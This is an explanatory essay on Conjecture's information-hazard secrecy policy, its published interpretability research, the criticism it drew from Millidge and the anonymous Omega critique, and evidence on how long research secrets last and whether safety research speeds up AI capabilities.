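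At first only she knows about the idea, so she has to judge it alone. If she thinks the saving is very unlikely to be real, she can mention it to anyone. If she is unsure, she should speak privately to the project leader or to Leahy, who can set up a separate secret project to test the idea while the original one stays public. They write an access list and move her notes to a restricted folder. The members then discuss the idea face to face where possible and put little in writing. She can tell other colleagues that she works on something secret, but not what it is.

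She then wants help from a colleague who knows more about training. The project leader and the other members have no objection, but Leahy can still refuse. Conjecture expected him to refuse only if he knew something about the colleague that the others did not, in which case he presumably could not always explain why.

At a social event, a researcher from another organisation describes much the same idea to the Conjecture researcher. She may ask how far he has got, but she may not tell him what she knows, even if they are unlikely to meet again. Conjecture foresaw this situation and regarded the delay in sharing as an advantage of the process. She should warn him against spreading the idea only if she is confident that the warning will reveal nothing. Otherwise, she should consult the project leader and Leahy first.

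If she said too much, she was supposed to report it to both of them before going back to the people who heard it. Leahy then decided whether she did it on purpose. Anyone who leaked deliberately would be dismissed immediately, including senior managers. Conjecture promised leniency for mistakes, especially in the first months, because it wanted people to report them quickly. If Leahy was suspected, Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside reviewers. In either case, everyone who knew the secret, and nobody else, could see how the decision was made. Conjecture also asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy.

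If the experiments show that the saving isn't real, the finding is harmless, but she still has to get it through both stages of approval, and she may well not bother for a negative result. That would be a small loss to the field. Millidge points out that researchers can rarely publish failures anyway, so an apparent gap in the literature is often an idea that several students have already tried and given up on.

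If the saving is real, the members might want to publish only the harmless half, that these components do very little. But a competent engineer might work out the rest from that. Somebody has to judge how much the statement reveals, and the outside reviewers can do so only if they know the secret too. The Lightcone commenter expected such consultations to lengthen the process from days to months and suggested asking reviewers to reply within a month.

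A finding could stay secret indefinitely, because the policy set no date for secrets to expire or be reconsidered. Conjecture planned to discuss the policy every quarter and have project leaders update their access lists, but it did not require them to ask whether each secret still needed keeping. A secret would be reconsidered only if a member proposed it.

### What came out

Conjecture posted much of its work on the forum LessWrong. The forum's page *Conjecture (org)* lists the company's first research directions as new ways of thinking about language models, interpretability methods that work on large models, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture published work on all three.

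The most technical paper was *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022). It addresses a basic problem in interpretability, which is that a single artificial neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, reacts to both dogs' noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of neurons. But a direction's meaning can also change. When the team strengthened a network's internal response to a picture of a cougar without changing its direction, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

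The paper explains this with geometry. In the simplest common design, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Each neuron in the first layer therefore divides the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary and is active on only one side. The boundaries of many neurons together divide the space into a vast number of flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons are active, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula plus a constant. When a stronger response crosses into other polytopes, different formulas apply and the meaning can change.

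Black, Sharkey and colleagues tested three predictions. The first was that small regions of this space would each have a single meaning. They grouped nearby internal responses in the image classifier and in GPT-2, and most groups had one clear theme, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the responses only by which neurons were active also worked. But many directions they found with a standard statistical method had a single meaning too, which makes polytopes seem less necessary.

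Their second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. This was true. The difference was small but statistically very clear, grew in later layers, and did not appear in an untrained network.

The third prediction, that a network's answer would change where boundaries were dense, was only partly right. The team found a dense shell of boundaries when they weakened a response, but when they strengthened it, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries. They were unsure whether the approach was worth its complexity, since the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

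Conjecture's work on singular value decomposition was simpler and more useful to researchers. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, or matrix. The decomposition finds the directions in which this matrix stretches its input most and ranks them by strength. Conjecture's researchers converted each direction into a list of the words it most affected. Many of the lists had an obvious theme, such as politics or recording equipment, while lists from random matrices had none. In one case, opposite ends of a direction stood for fire and ice. In the later layers of a medium-sized GPT-2, about 70–80% of the top 50 directions made sense to a human reader.

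The researchers labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, then had GPT-3 label more. Both methods were rough, because the human labellers used a subjective threshold and GPT-3 tended to find themes in meaningless lists. But deleting a direction from the model changed its predictions about that direction's theme much more than its predictions about other themes. Other groups have since developed related methods. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses this kind of decomposition to separate the overlapping computations inside one part of a model, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) uses it to avoid training a second network to interpret the first.

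In "Simulators", a conceptual essay, a Conjecture researcher writing as janus argued that GPT has learned to continue any text, so it can produce the words of many different characters without being any of them. This would make it neither an agent with goals nor a tool that answers questions, which were what older writing on AI risk mostly imagined. Janus wrote that GPT does not seem to be a roleplayer, "only that it roleplays", in a passage that the forum commenter violet hour later quoted. On this view, as Zack M. Davis explained in a review, the assistant that people meet in ChatGPT is one such character and not the AI itself. Davis thought "simulator" was perhaps the wrong word but considered the distinction very important. It matters for safety because asking what GPT wants may be a mistake if the answer depends on which character it is producing.

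Conjecture considered these three works safe. Its examples of hazardous information all concern training networks faster, and none of the works explains how to do that. The experiments used small public models that were years old. Janus described what GPT does, which might help people write better prompts but would not help them build a stronger model. The decomposition work comes closest to a practical tool, but it edits a model that has already been trained.

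Even so, all three could conceivably have led to more capable AI, which was enough for a new project to start as a secret. Conjecture may have begun some of this work before the rules existed. If not, the reviewers either cleared it through the full process or interpreted "conceivably" loosely. Leahy was a co-author of the polytope paper, and so were Alfour and Black, the next two in line for his role. Only the outside reviewers could check that paper independently, and Conjecture had not yet recruited them in July 2022.

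The published work is weak evidence of how much the policy held back. If Conjecture made an important discovery about training and kept it secret, the public record would look the same as if there had been no discovery.

### Conjecture's verdict on itself

In *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*, written in November 2022, Leahy, Black, Alfour and Chris Scammell concluded that most of Conjecture's efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment. Conjecture had spent months each on polytopes and "Simulators". The four writers called the present practical value of polytopes "negligible", because the theory did not let anyone do something new. "Simulators" had been popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about GPT had not found it much help.

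Four months in, Conjecture reported that many people had expressed support for the policy, but no other organisation had publicly adopted a similar one, and it knew of only one that had done so privately. Developers continued to release more capable models at the same pace. The policy had therefore achieved little of what Conjecture hoped for outside the company. It may have prevented leaks from inside, but there is no way to measure that.

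In its retrospective, Conjecture also did not attribute any harm to secrecy. It attributed delays to too much polishing, done partly from fear of embarrassment and partly to impress funders. It had spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, and thought this had slowed progress.

Millidge's essay suggests drawbacks of secrecy that the retrospective left out, though he did not name Conjecture and may have been describing several places. In his experience, people who could not tell colleagues about their work became isolated and lost the chance to find mistakes by explaining a problem aloud. They also overrated their ideas. People who thought an idea was dangerous seldom searched the literature properly, and several times Millidge learned such a secret and recognised it as a published method that had given mixed results for years. Conjecture's procedure for new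 projects did not specifically require a literature search.

Conjecture had anticipated some of this in the policy. Its staff were mostly young immigrants who did much of their socialising with each other, and they often talked about their projects. Conjecture considered giving people some work that was not secret, and adding a trusted friend to a project who would know only its outline. It promised neither, and said the difficulty of keeping secrets "should be embraced". It also insisted that knowing a secret was no mark of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. But Millidge had seen access to hazardous ideas become a sign of rank, with people gaining prestige by claiming, uncheckably, to have one.

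After the retrospective, Conjecture tried to publish faster and in less polished form. It had come to believe that short experiments and unpublished results held a lot of knowledge that researchers ought to share, which is close to what EleutherAI had been practising in its public channels. Hazardous information was exempt from the change and still went through the full process, so the decision about a project's level now mattered more.

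The retrospective also contains a small example of Conjecture disclosing a fact without its details. Conjecture reported that a few engineers had built software for running and studying large models that was comparable to that of many large industry laboratories, and better in some respects. It did not explain how they built it, so competitors learned that Conjecture had good tools but got no help in building their own.

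### Cognitive Emulation

Three months later, Conjecture tried the same thing with a whole research programme. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) introduced the company's new main proposal for safe AI and included a note that reviewers inside and outside the company had checked the post under the policy. Because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, Conjecture said it would share few technical details for the time being.

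Conjecture did share its aim. It objected to making AI more capable by enlarging networks that nobody understands. It wanted to build systems that reason roughly as people do, using parts that their makers understand. It did not mean to copy the brain. A part could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it produced the result that human reasoning would and had no hidden side effects. Some parts would remain mysterious, but developers would keep these few and know where they were.

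Such a system's abilities should stay within a human range, and its makers should be able to tell if it was about to leave that range. Conjecture did not claim that the system would share human values or that anyone could safely leave it unsupervised. A careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster with it. Conjecture hoped that careful users could apply such systems to the harder problem of controlling AI much smarter than people.

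Conjecture did not say how to build a cognitive emulation system. It named no first component, no experiment and no test outsiders could use to tell whether a system had stayed within the human range. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* wrote that the post lacked the detail needed to evaluate the proposal. Another had no objection if Conjecture had a secret method, but thought the published part read like a wish rather than a research agenda. Several asked for a concrete line of research.

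Conjecture withheld details of its approach even though it said the approach was a slower route to AGI. Companies racing to build AGI should have little use for a slower method, but they could take one part of it without the rest. A technique that makes each step of a model's reasoning more reliable would be valuable in an ordinary product, much as readable intermediate steps were. Conjecture also said that it was combining existing ideas and had invented none of them. If so, it may have been mainly keeping secret which published ideas it considered worth combining, and the policy treated interest in a published technique as hazardous when the technique sped up training.

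The post's partial disclosure protected the method, at least at first. Readers could still criticise the general strategy, for instance by asking whether such a system could compete with ordinary ones or would be ready in time. But they could not check the central claim that people can build a useful system this way and predict its limits, and that claim was the reason to prefer Conjecture's approach to anyone else's.

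Conjecture disclosed somewhat more in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*. It proposed training language models for specific, predictable tasks, building larger systems from separate components, and using language models sparingly within them. It would start by automating real workflows and move on to harder ones. The usual plan, by contrast, is to train one very general model and add agents on top. The introduction describes Conjecture's design more than it provides evidence that the design keeps a system within known limits.

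### Later versions of the policy

The February 2023 post shows that Conjecture was still using the policy seven months after publishing it. By then it had outside reviewers, though the post does not name them. The version on the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the three levels and nearly all the procedures. It is still dated July 2022 but has been edited since.

Most of the edits are minor. One passage now gives job titles instead of names for the people who would take over from Leahy as coordinator, though another still gives their first names. The edits also removed the four suggested outside reviewers. A strong majority of trusted outsiders must still approve publication, but the list of them that the text refers to as "above" is missing. Readers therefore cannot tell who holds the only independent check on what Conjecture releases.

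Conjecture had also promised to revisit the clause on new projects after some months and write better guidelines for choosing a level. The later version omits this promise but keeps the clause unchanged, including the word "conceivably". These changes look like tidying rather than a retreat from secrecy, and they do not show what Conjecture learned from its quarterly reviews. In 2022, one reader had asked for a follow-up after six months and anticipated that an honest report on the policy might itself reveal something secret.

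## How safety researchers and open-source advocates responded

Conjecture thanked eight outsiders by name, several of them safety researchers, for comments on a draft of its policy. They included Leo Gao, the lead author of *The Pile*, and all four researchers Conjecture gave as examples of possible outside reviewers. Conjecture said that reviewers disagreed about some of the content or presentation, but not who objected to what, so its thanks do not show that any of the eight endorsed the policy.

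### Comments on the policy

When the policy appeared on LessWrong, readers mostly discussed how to make it work. Several thanked Conjecture for publishing it, and one called it a great draft. No one argued that Conjecture should simply publish its research. Many LessWrong readers already feared powerful AI, so their mild reception is a poor guide to what machine-learning researchers elsewhere would have thought.

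The Lightcone commenter who expected outside reviews to take months also disliked the unanimous consent requirement, and opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that needs to work fast. The commenter preferred to have one person decide, or to let some number of colleagues veto that person's decision.

In a follow-up, a commenter proposed deadlines for the coordinator, Leahy. He would answer requests to share private information the same day and requests to add a collaborator to a secret project within two days. If someone wanted to change a project's level, he would give his view within five working days. Without such rules, the commenter predicted, a project would one day finish two months late because Leahy had been too busy to say who could see it. Such a delay would result more from the procedure than from secrecy, and a charity with the same rules would face it too. Conjecture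 could have set the deadlines without revealing anything.

Another reader suggested that staff prepare statements about what Conjecture's systems could do. People who already knew a secret could check each statement for indirect leaks, and employees could rehearse the statements instead of working out mid-conversation what a remark would give away. The reader admitted that Conjecture would then have to protect a store of highly sensitive text.

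A reader asked what Conjecture would recommend to friends who discuss capabilities to estimate how soon AGI will come, a question the policy did not cover. Cameron D. was still puzzling over much the same question in 2026.

Conjecture also posted the policy on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. The post drew three comments. One commenter found the model interesting but feared that reduced communication inside the company could do more harm than the leaks it prevented, and assumed that Conjecture had weighed the two. The post gives reasons on both sides, but its only calculation is about leaks, and it doesn't estimate what research would lose if colleagues stopped talking to each other.

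Another comment advised against making hazardous ideas funny, because funny ideas are more tempting to share, and asked how an employer could find out whether someone would give away secrets when angry or desperate. Conjecture's policy already warned that stressed or isolated employees are more likely to leak, and that long-running or frightening secret projects add to the risk.

Conjecture had invited feedback, but its later version of the policy kept the consensus rules and the single coordinator.

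### Secrecy as an obstacle to science

A year later, Millidge made a broader case against secrecy in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*. He wrote that he was fairly convinced of the need to keep hazardous ideas secret when he joined the alignment community, but that experience led him to oppose the practice in all but exceptional circumstances. He blamed its failures on ordinary social dynamics and did not accuse anyone of bad intentions.

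He argued that scientific progress comes from large numbers of people building on each other's work, and that even outstanding individuals rarely complete a field alone. He gave the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. If only the experts of that year had been allowed to know about later advances, almost everyone who has contributed since would have stayed out of the field. He also argued that Albert Einstein, who was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, could not have made them if physicists had shared their research only among professors at a few elite universities.

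Millidge concluded that a circle of trusted insiders cannot replace open discussion. Its members would have too many requests to judge, and the people who happen to be prominent early in a field are unlikely to produce most of its ideas. He also compared alignment researchers with capabilities researchers, who are more numerous, share results freely and get clearer feedback from experiments. If alignment researchers also hide their work from each other, they fall further behind.

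The comparison is the strongest part of his case, because Conjecture cared about the relative speed of capabilities and alignment research. The historical examples are weaker. They show that secrecy slows a field down, which is what Conjecture wanted for capabilities research, so they count against the policy only to the extent that it also slowed alignment.

Some readers on LessWrong disputed Millidge's account of progress. They argued that a small group can find the few compact ideas that open up a field, and that many others then work out the consequences. Their example was Claude Shannon, who developed information theory with few or no rivals close behind. If AGI depends on an idea like that, one person's silence could delay it considerably. Other readers thought that somebody else would soon have made Shannon's discoveries.

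An alignment researcher also criticised Millidge's proposed rule, under which an idea counts as hazardous only if it already works on real systems at scale. The researcher compared current AI to aeroplanes and a future kind of AI to rockets. Early rockets would perform far worse than the best aeroplanes, and would not fly until rocket fuel was invented. The fuel would be important progress, but testing it on an aeroplane would not show this. The objection therefore gives people who expect AGI to need new ideas a reason to reject the rule, but matters less to those who expect AGI to come from larger versions of existing models.

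The same researcher thought the hazard depends on who is speaking, since people ignore a stranger's guess but listen to a leader in the field. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. The researcher also suggested keeping quiet about an idea that capabilities researchers are likely to publish soon anyway, and working on something else in the meantime. This does little harm to alignment research if there is other useful work to do.

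### The critique of June 2023

Millidge's objections apply to any secretive laboratory, but the longest public criticism of Conjecture is mostly about the company itself. Two anonymous writers calling themselves Omega posted *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* in June 2023, the second in a series on organisations with more than $10 million a year. The LessWrong copy describes them as a technical safety researcher with over four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They withheld their names because they thought signing would be professionally unwise.

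Critics sent Conjecture a draft of their critique and published its reply. Conjecture called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, though it responded to some of the criticisms.

#### Research quality

Omega rated most of Conjecture's public research as poor. It thought that all of this research combined would not have made an acceptable workshop paper, which has to meet a lower standard than a main conference paper. Conjecture's researchers often left their assumptions unstated, chose convenient evidence and did not say how confident they were. Omega regarded the secrecy policy as a fairly standard way to divide up confidential research, similar to policies at hedge funds, and did not consider it evidence of research ability.

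Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and said it had already written about this. A commenter named Marius defended the research more firmly than Conjecture did. He noted that the company had presented much of it as preliminary, and said he knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of its work on singular value decomposition and sparse coding, two ways to find meaningful features in a network. Omega counted this in Conjecture's favour.

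The secrecy policy makes it harder to judge Conjecture's results. Omega acknowledged that Conjecture might have withheld some research because of the policy, and Conjecture could not use research it refused to show to answer a complaint about weak results. It conceded the point and did not hint that it had better work in secret.

Secrecy also led to a dispute over Cognitive Emulation, a programme whose methods Conjecture kept private. Omega thought the project extremely ambitious and could not evaluate it without details. It asked Conjecture to publish more or, if the details were hazardous, to show them to a few trusted safety researchers. Conjecture complained that the critique did not engage with its current direction, and Omega replied that there was little public information to engage with. Both were right. The confidential review Omega suggested would have fitted Conjecture's policy,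 which already allowed staff to share private information with outside groups.

#### Trustworthiness

Omega feared that Leahy told people whatever they would find most persuasive. According to its sources, he emphasised products to investors and safety to effective altruists, and Conjecture exaggerated its standing among safety researchers to government. The sources wanted confidentiality, so Omega gave few details. Conjecture objected that it could not respond to private conversations whose details Omega had obscured, and Omega agreed that this made it hard to give a substantive answer.

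Marius had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Omega answered that some of its sources had spoken to the investors. It said Leahy's pitch made Conjecture sound like a company mainly concerned with products, but did not claim that he hid his interest in safety. Readers cannot settle this because Omega asked them to trust undisclosed evidence, as Conjecture did with anyone who wanted to assess its secret research.

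The critique also discussed Leahy's 2019 announcement that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model. On one standard test, his version had a perplexity of 43.79 (lower is better), compared with 18.34 for OpenAI's full model and 29.41 for its smallest. Leahy later admitted that his measurements were faulty and that he had acted rashly. Omega thought the episode showed a lack of rigour. Conjecture thought it unfair to present mistakes he had publicly admitted as evidence of low integrity, and Omega then revised the passage to make the admission clearer.

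Omega held Leahy partly responsible for speeding up the race to build AI, because EleutherAI had helped create Stability AI, a company that releases most of its models openly. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's Discord server. Omega also reported that Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, was among those who had privately warned EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Conjecture replied that the real danger came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone worried about a race should push for a ban. Omega shared some of these concerns but did not think they addressed its own. It considered Conjecture's contribution to the race far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

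#### Whether the policy would last

Omega linked the policy to Leahy's changes of mind about releasing models. In July 2019 he published the training code and smaller versions of his GPT-2 copy. He planned to release the full version, but people at OpenAI and a researcher then at MIRI helped to dissuade him, and he waited until a week after OpenAI had released its own. Two years later he was arguing for the release of large models, and a year after that he introduced one of the most restrictive policies at any AI company. Omega would not have recommended such a strict policy and doubted that it would last.

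A commenter objected that it is unfair to criticise people for changing their minds, since this discourages them from doing so in public. Omega replied that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or explanation. That exaggerates the change, since EleutherAI had never released everything. But even if Leahy had been consistent, the policy had no legal force, and either he or a majority of the owners could cancel it. Omega raised this because Conjecture had repeatedly cited the policy as a reason to trust the company more than other laboratories.

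A charity's director can usually cancel an internal policy as well, but Omega added that investors would put a company under pressure to do so. This is only partly convincing, because investors often like secrecy. A cheaper way to train models is worth more to a company if competitors don't know about it, so commercial interest and the policy would both favour silence.

The policy did not address the greater commercial danger. It restricted what staff could tell others but left Conjecture free to use hazardous discoveries in its own systems. Omega expected that Conjecture might eventually fail to make progress with its products and decide to train larger language models to improve them. The company could do that without breaking the policy, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

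#### Who could hold Conjecture to account

Omega objected to secrecy mainly because it concentrated power in Leahy, the only person who could see all of Conjecture's work. Other employees would struggle to judge the company's strategy or tell whether it was making AI more dangerous.

Omega regarded employees as an important check on technology companies, because they can protest or leave. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military AI project, after employees objected. Some of the safety researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they feared that the company was contributing to the danger. In both cases, the staff knew what their employer was doing.

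This objection applies to secrecy between colleagues, whether or not the organisation makes a profit. A laboratory could hide all its research from outsiders and keep this check if its own staff could see each other's work. Conjecture had decided against such internal sharing for fear of leaks. Omega was unsure how serious the problem was at the time, because it depended on how much Conjecture actually kept from its staff.

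Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the company turned to Cognitive Emulation. One commenter understood that Leahy had told the team to switch and that most of its members left as a result. Their departures acted as a check on a decision they could see, but people outside a secret project would have had no such chance to object.

Investors are a separate problem. According to Omega, the founders held most of the voting shares, and venture capital firms owned about a third of the company. Omega recommended that Conjecture arrange for votes to pass to an independent board if the company became valuable enough or if there were signs that AGI was close, while the founders and investors kept their financial stakes. The board would give someone other than Leahy the authority to ask about secret research and stop it, though it would not make that research public.

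Conjecture did not discuss the policy or this proposal in its reply. A commenter who thought the critique unfair defended the policy, saying that merely having a document on hazardous information put Conjecture well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a policy without legal force was better than none. The commenter also said that OpenAI's charter had not stopped the company from turning to profit. That is a fair warning about relying on corporate structures, but it applies even more strongly to an internal policy that the chief executive can cancel.

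#### Outside scrutiny

Conjecture had published no peer-reviewed articles, and Omega wanted it to submit its best work to a machine-learning conference. Omega also reported that people who gave Conjecture negative feedback in private often got a defensive answer or a stream of arguments that missed their main point.

Conjecture answered that it had already been unusually open. In August 2022 it had discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, and about 15 people who recommended grants for the fund. Conjecture considered this a more thorough audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone. It complained that Omega had used confidential material from those discussions, and offered to publish them if the other participants agreed. Omega replied that over 90% of its critique was based on public information and its own impressions,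 but it removed one reference and some details of Conjecture's growth plans.

The discussions show that a secretive company can let selected people examine its strategy. Funders can refuse money, but job applicants, other researchers and the public learn nothing from an audit whose findings stay private. Conjecture also offered to debate anyone publicly, but Omega had no time to take part. Conjecture's other proposal, a standard questionnaire for all AI organisations, would have helped more people because readers could have compared laboratories' answers.

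Marius at first thought that publicly advising people not to work somewhere required very strong evidence. Another commenter, Rohin, pointed out that organisations promote themselves and have a strong incentive to correct critics' errors, while critics gain little by speaking up. Marius came to agree that advice against an employer needs no more evidence than advice in its favour. This argument is weaker for a secretive employer, which may be unable to correct an error without revealing something it wants to hide.

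### How readers received the critique

Readers were divided over the critique. At one point it had a net score of 113 from 80 votes on the EA Forum, but 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. These votes were about Conjecture and whether Omega had treated it fairly, so they are weak evidence of support for secrecy.

Much of the discussion concerned Conjecture as an employer. One commenter had heard at least six accounts from people who had worked there or considered it, and none were positive. An employee replied that they enjoyed the work and had grown professionally, and that all six colleagues they asked felt they had grown too. Neither sample was random. Omega first advised people not to work at Conjecture at all, but within days it softened this to say they should generally prefer most other safety organisations.

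In an exchange with omega in *omega's shortform*, a reader called Oli strongly disagreed with omega's critiques of Conjecture and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory omega had covered first. But Oli wanted more people to examine such organisations, especially after the collapse of FTX, and thought the evidence about Leahy's character was the most important part of the Conjecture critique.

### Open-source advocates

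Few open-source advocates addressed the policy itself, probably because it applied only to Conjecture. EleutherAI kept releasing models, and anyone could still download the ones it had already published.

In February 2023 Mostaque said, in a remark that Omega quoted, that "Eleuther basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities at Stability AI and those working on alignment at Conjecture. He presented this as a division of labour and did not mention secrecy. He also left out EleutherAI itself, which was by then setting up its own nonprofit organisation. In June 2023 Mostaque sat on the board of this open laboratory, as did Leahy, who was also running the secretive Conjecture.

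Nat Friedman, the former head of the software-sharing site GitHub, funded both approaches by sponsoring EleutherAI and investing in Conjecture. Omega described him as a strong advocate of open source who had expressed scepticism about AI safety, and thought his views fitted poorly with Conjecture's policy. But an investor can favour open software in general and still accept one company keeping its methods secret. If Friedman knew about the policy, his investment shows that it did not deter him, but not that he agreed with it.

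## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Conjecture's critics argued mostly about the company, but whether any laboratory should keep hazardous research secret depends on facts that have little to do with Conjecture. The benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks only if a withheld idea stays unknown for a useful length of time and safety research helps people build stronger AI. The case for releasing models depends on whether outsiders do more good than harm with them.

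### How long a secret lasts

Suppose n other teams could find a withheld idea, each independently and at a constant rate of r a month. Their combined rate is nr a month, so the average wait until the first team finds it is 1/(nr) months. With ten teams at a rate of 0.1 each, secrecy delays the discovery by one month on average. With two teams at 0.02 each, the average delay is 25 months. The chance that nobody has found the idea after t months is e^(−nrt), which after three months is about 5% for the ten teams and 89% for the two.

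A laboratory using this formula has to estimate how many others are close to the same idea. Conjecture's policy had project leaders discuss who already knew a given piece of information, which is easier to find out but less informative.

Some of the teams that find the idea may also keep quiet. If only one of the ten would publish, the average wait for publication rises from one month to ten. Conjecture hoped for this kind of effect when it invited other organisations to copy its policy. But the longer wait protects only against people who learn from publications. Conjecture mainly feared the leading laboratories, and a leading laboratory that finds an idea can use it without telling anybody. Silence still delays that danger only until the first such laboratory finds the idea for itself.

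The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Teams read the same papers and get access to the same new models, so an idea that was out of reach last year can become obvious to several of them at once.

EleutherAI's members kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting for a while, which allows a rough test of secrecy. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, dates the technique's discovery to July 2020, within about two months of the GPT-3 paper. Early users of OpenAI's interface and of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game, noticed that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, but could often manage it if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Enthusiasts discussed this widely, and Gwern highlighted it on a public page about the model.

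Gwern lists EleutherAI among the later rediscoverers of the technique, ahead of several academic groups, but Leahy recalls that members found it before anyone else. Leahy may have meant before any academic did. But if Gwern's chronology is right, EleutherAI's members were keeping an idea secret that other people were already discussing openly, which is the failure to search the literature that Millidge complained of.

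*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) traces the idea to earlier research, from 2017 and 2021, in which models wrote out steps for arithmetic problems.

A single wait of two months is weak evidence about the average, though it looks like the crowded case. If waits follow the formula, it is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average anywhere from half a month to about six and a half years.

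The case is more informative about what happened after the discovery. As Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the academic paper that gave the technique its name came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Users had therefore known the trick for about a year and a half before most researchers paid attention to it. The paper added measurements, testing manually written worked examples on five benchmarks. According to the survey, the size of the improvement caused much excitement and led to further research.

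Others then moved quickly. In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* showed that a user could leave out the worked examples and add "Let's think step by step" to any question. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* cites five papers from 2021 and 2022 that had models write out explanations before answering.

This history gives some support to Conjecture's presumption against showing interest in published techniques. Anyone could read about the idea, but most researchers ignored it until somebody credible showed that it worked. If EleutherAI had published careful measurements as soon as its members found the technique, the excitement might have come up to a year and a half earlier. Publishing might also have made no difference, because several academic groups were close behind. Nobody knows where in that range the effect would have fallen.

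Chain-of-thought prompting was also unusually easy to find, since anyone with access to GPT-3 could discover it by accident. The ideas that worried Conjecture most, about training networks faster, cost far more to test. Gated attention is a recent example. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words to draw on, and a gate is a small added component that can turn its output up or down. Gates of various kinds had been common in neural networks since the 1990s, but few people had measured what they contributed. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants, using models of 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters and a dataset of 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It found that a gate in one particular place consistently helped.

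Few teams could have paid for those experiments, so a laboratory that kept such a result secret could expect to stay ahead for longer. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, published the result in May 2025. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next adopted the gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that a rival's model, Kimi K3, was using the same idea by September 2026. The result had therefore spread to a competitor within 16 months, though it is unknown whether the competitor would have found it anyway.

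Secretive laboratories could supply much better evidence than these anecdotes. A laboratory could record the date of each idea it withholds and the date somebody else publishes it, then release the intervals between them without describing any idea that is still secret. This would have taken Conjecture little extra work, since it already kept written access lists for its secret projects. A few dozen intervals would show whether its secrets typically lasted weeks or years.

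### Whether safety research makes AI stronger

The clearest documented case of interpretability work shaping the design of new models began with induction heads, which are pairs of attention components that complete repeated patterns. The first component marks each word with the word before it. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the second component uses those marks to find the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to write "B" again. Interpretability researchers reported in 2022 that transformers suddenly get better at learning from their prompts when these pairs form during training.

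Before the end of the year, Fu, Dao and colleagues had used this finding to design a different kind of model in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). A transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, which takes much more computation as texts get longer. State space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size. They need less computation on long texts, but had performed worse than transformers on language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave them two small tests drawn from the explanation of how transformers learn from a prompt. In the induction head test, a model has to recall the symbol that followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must answer "2".

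The existing state space models did badly, especially on the first test. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models could not reliably remember a symbol that followed a particular event or compare symbols across a sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 keeps recent symbols in order, and another stores a chosen symbol for the rest of the text. H3 compares symbols by multiplying the outputs of the two parts.

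| Model | Induction head test (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest did better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. Fu and colleagues also trained larger hybrids, of up to 2.7 billion parameters, on EleutherAI's Pile. These beat transformers of the same size on most tasks in a standard benchmark and could generate text 2.4 times as fast. The project drew on an interpretability finding and an openly published dataset.

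It is less clear how much credit the interpretability work deserves. Fu and colleagues cite a separate source for associative recall, so they might have noticed the weakness without knowing about induction heads. But the interpretability work had a lasting influence on ordinary capabilities research. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trace the recall task to the induction-head research and describe it as a popular way to assess promising new designs with little compute. They ran over 3,000 experiments on recall and a related copying task. Mamba, a newer state space model, succeeded only within a very narrow range of learning rates, the setting that controls how far each training step changes a model. Earlier comparisons had missed that range and made Mamba look weaker than it was.

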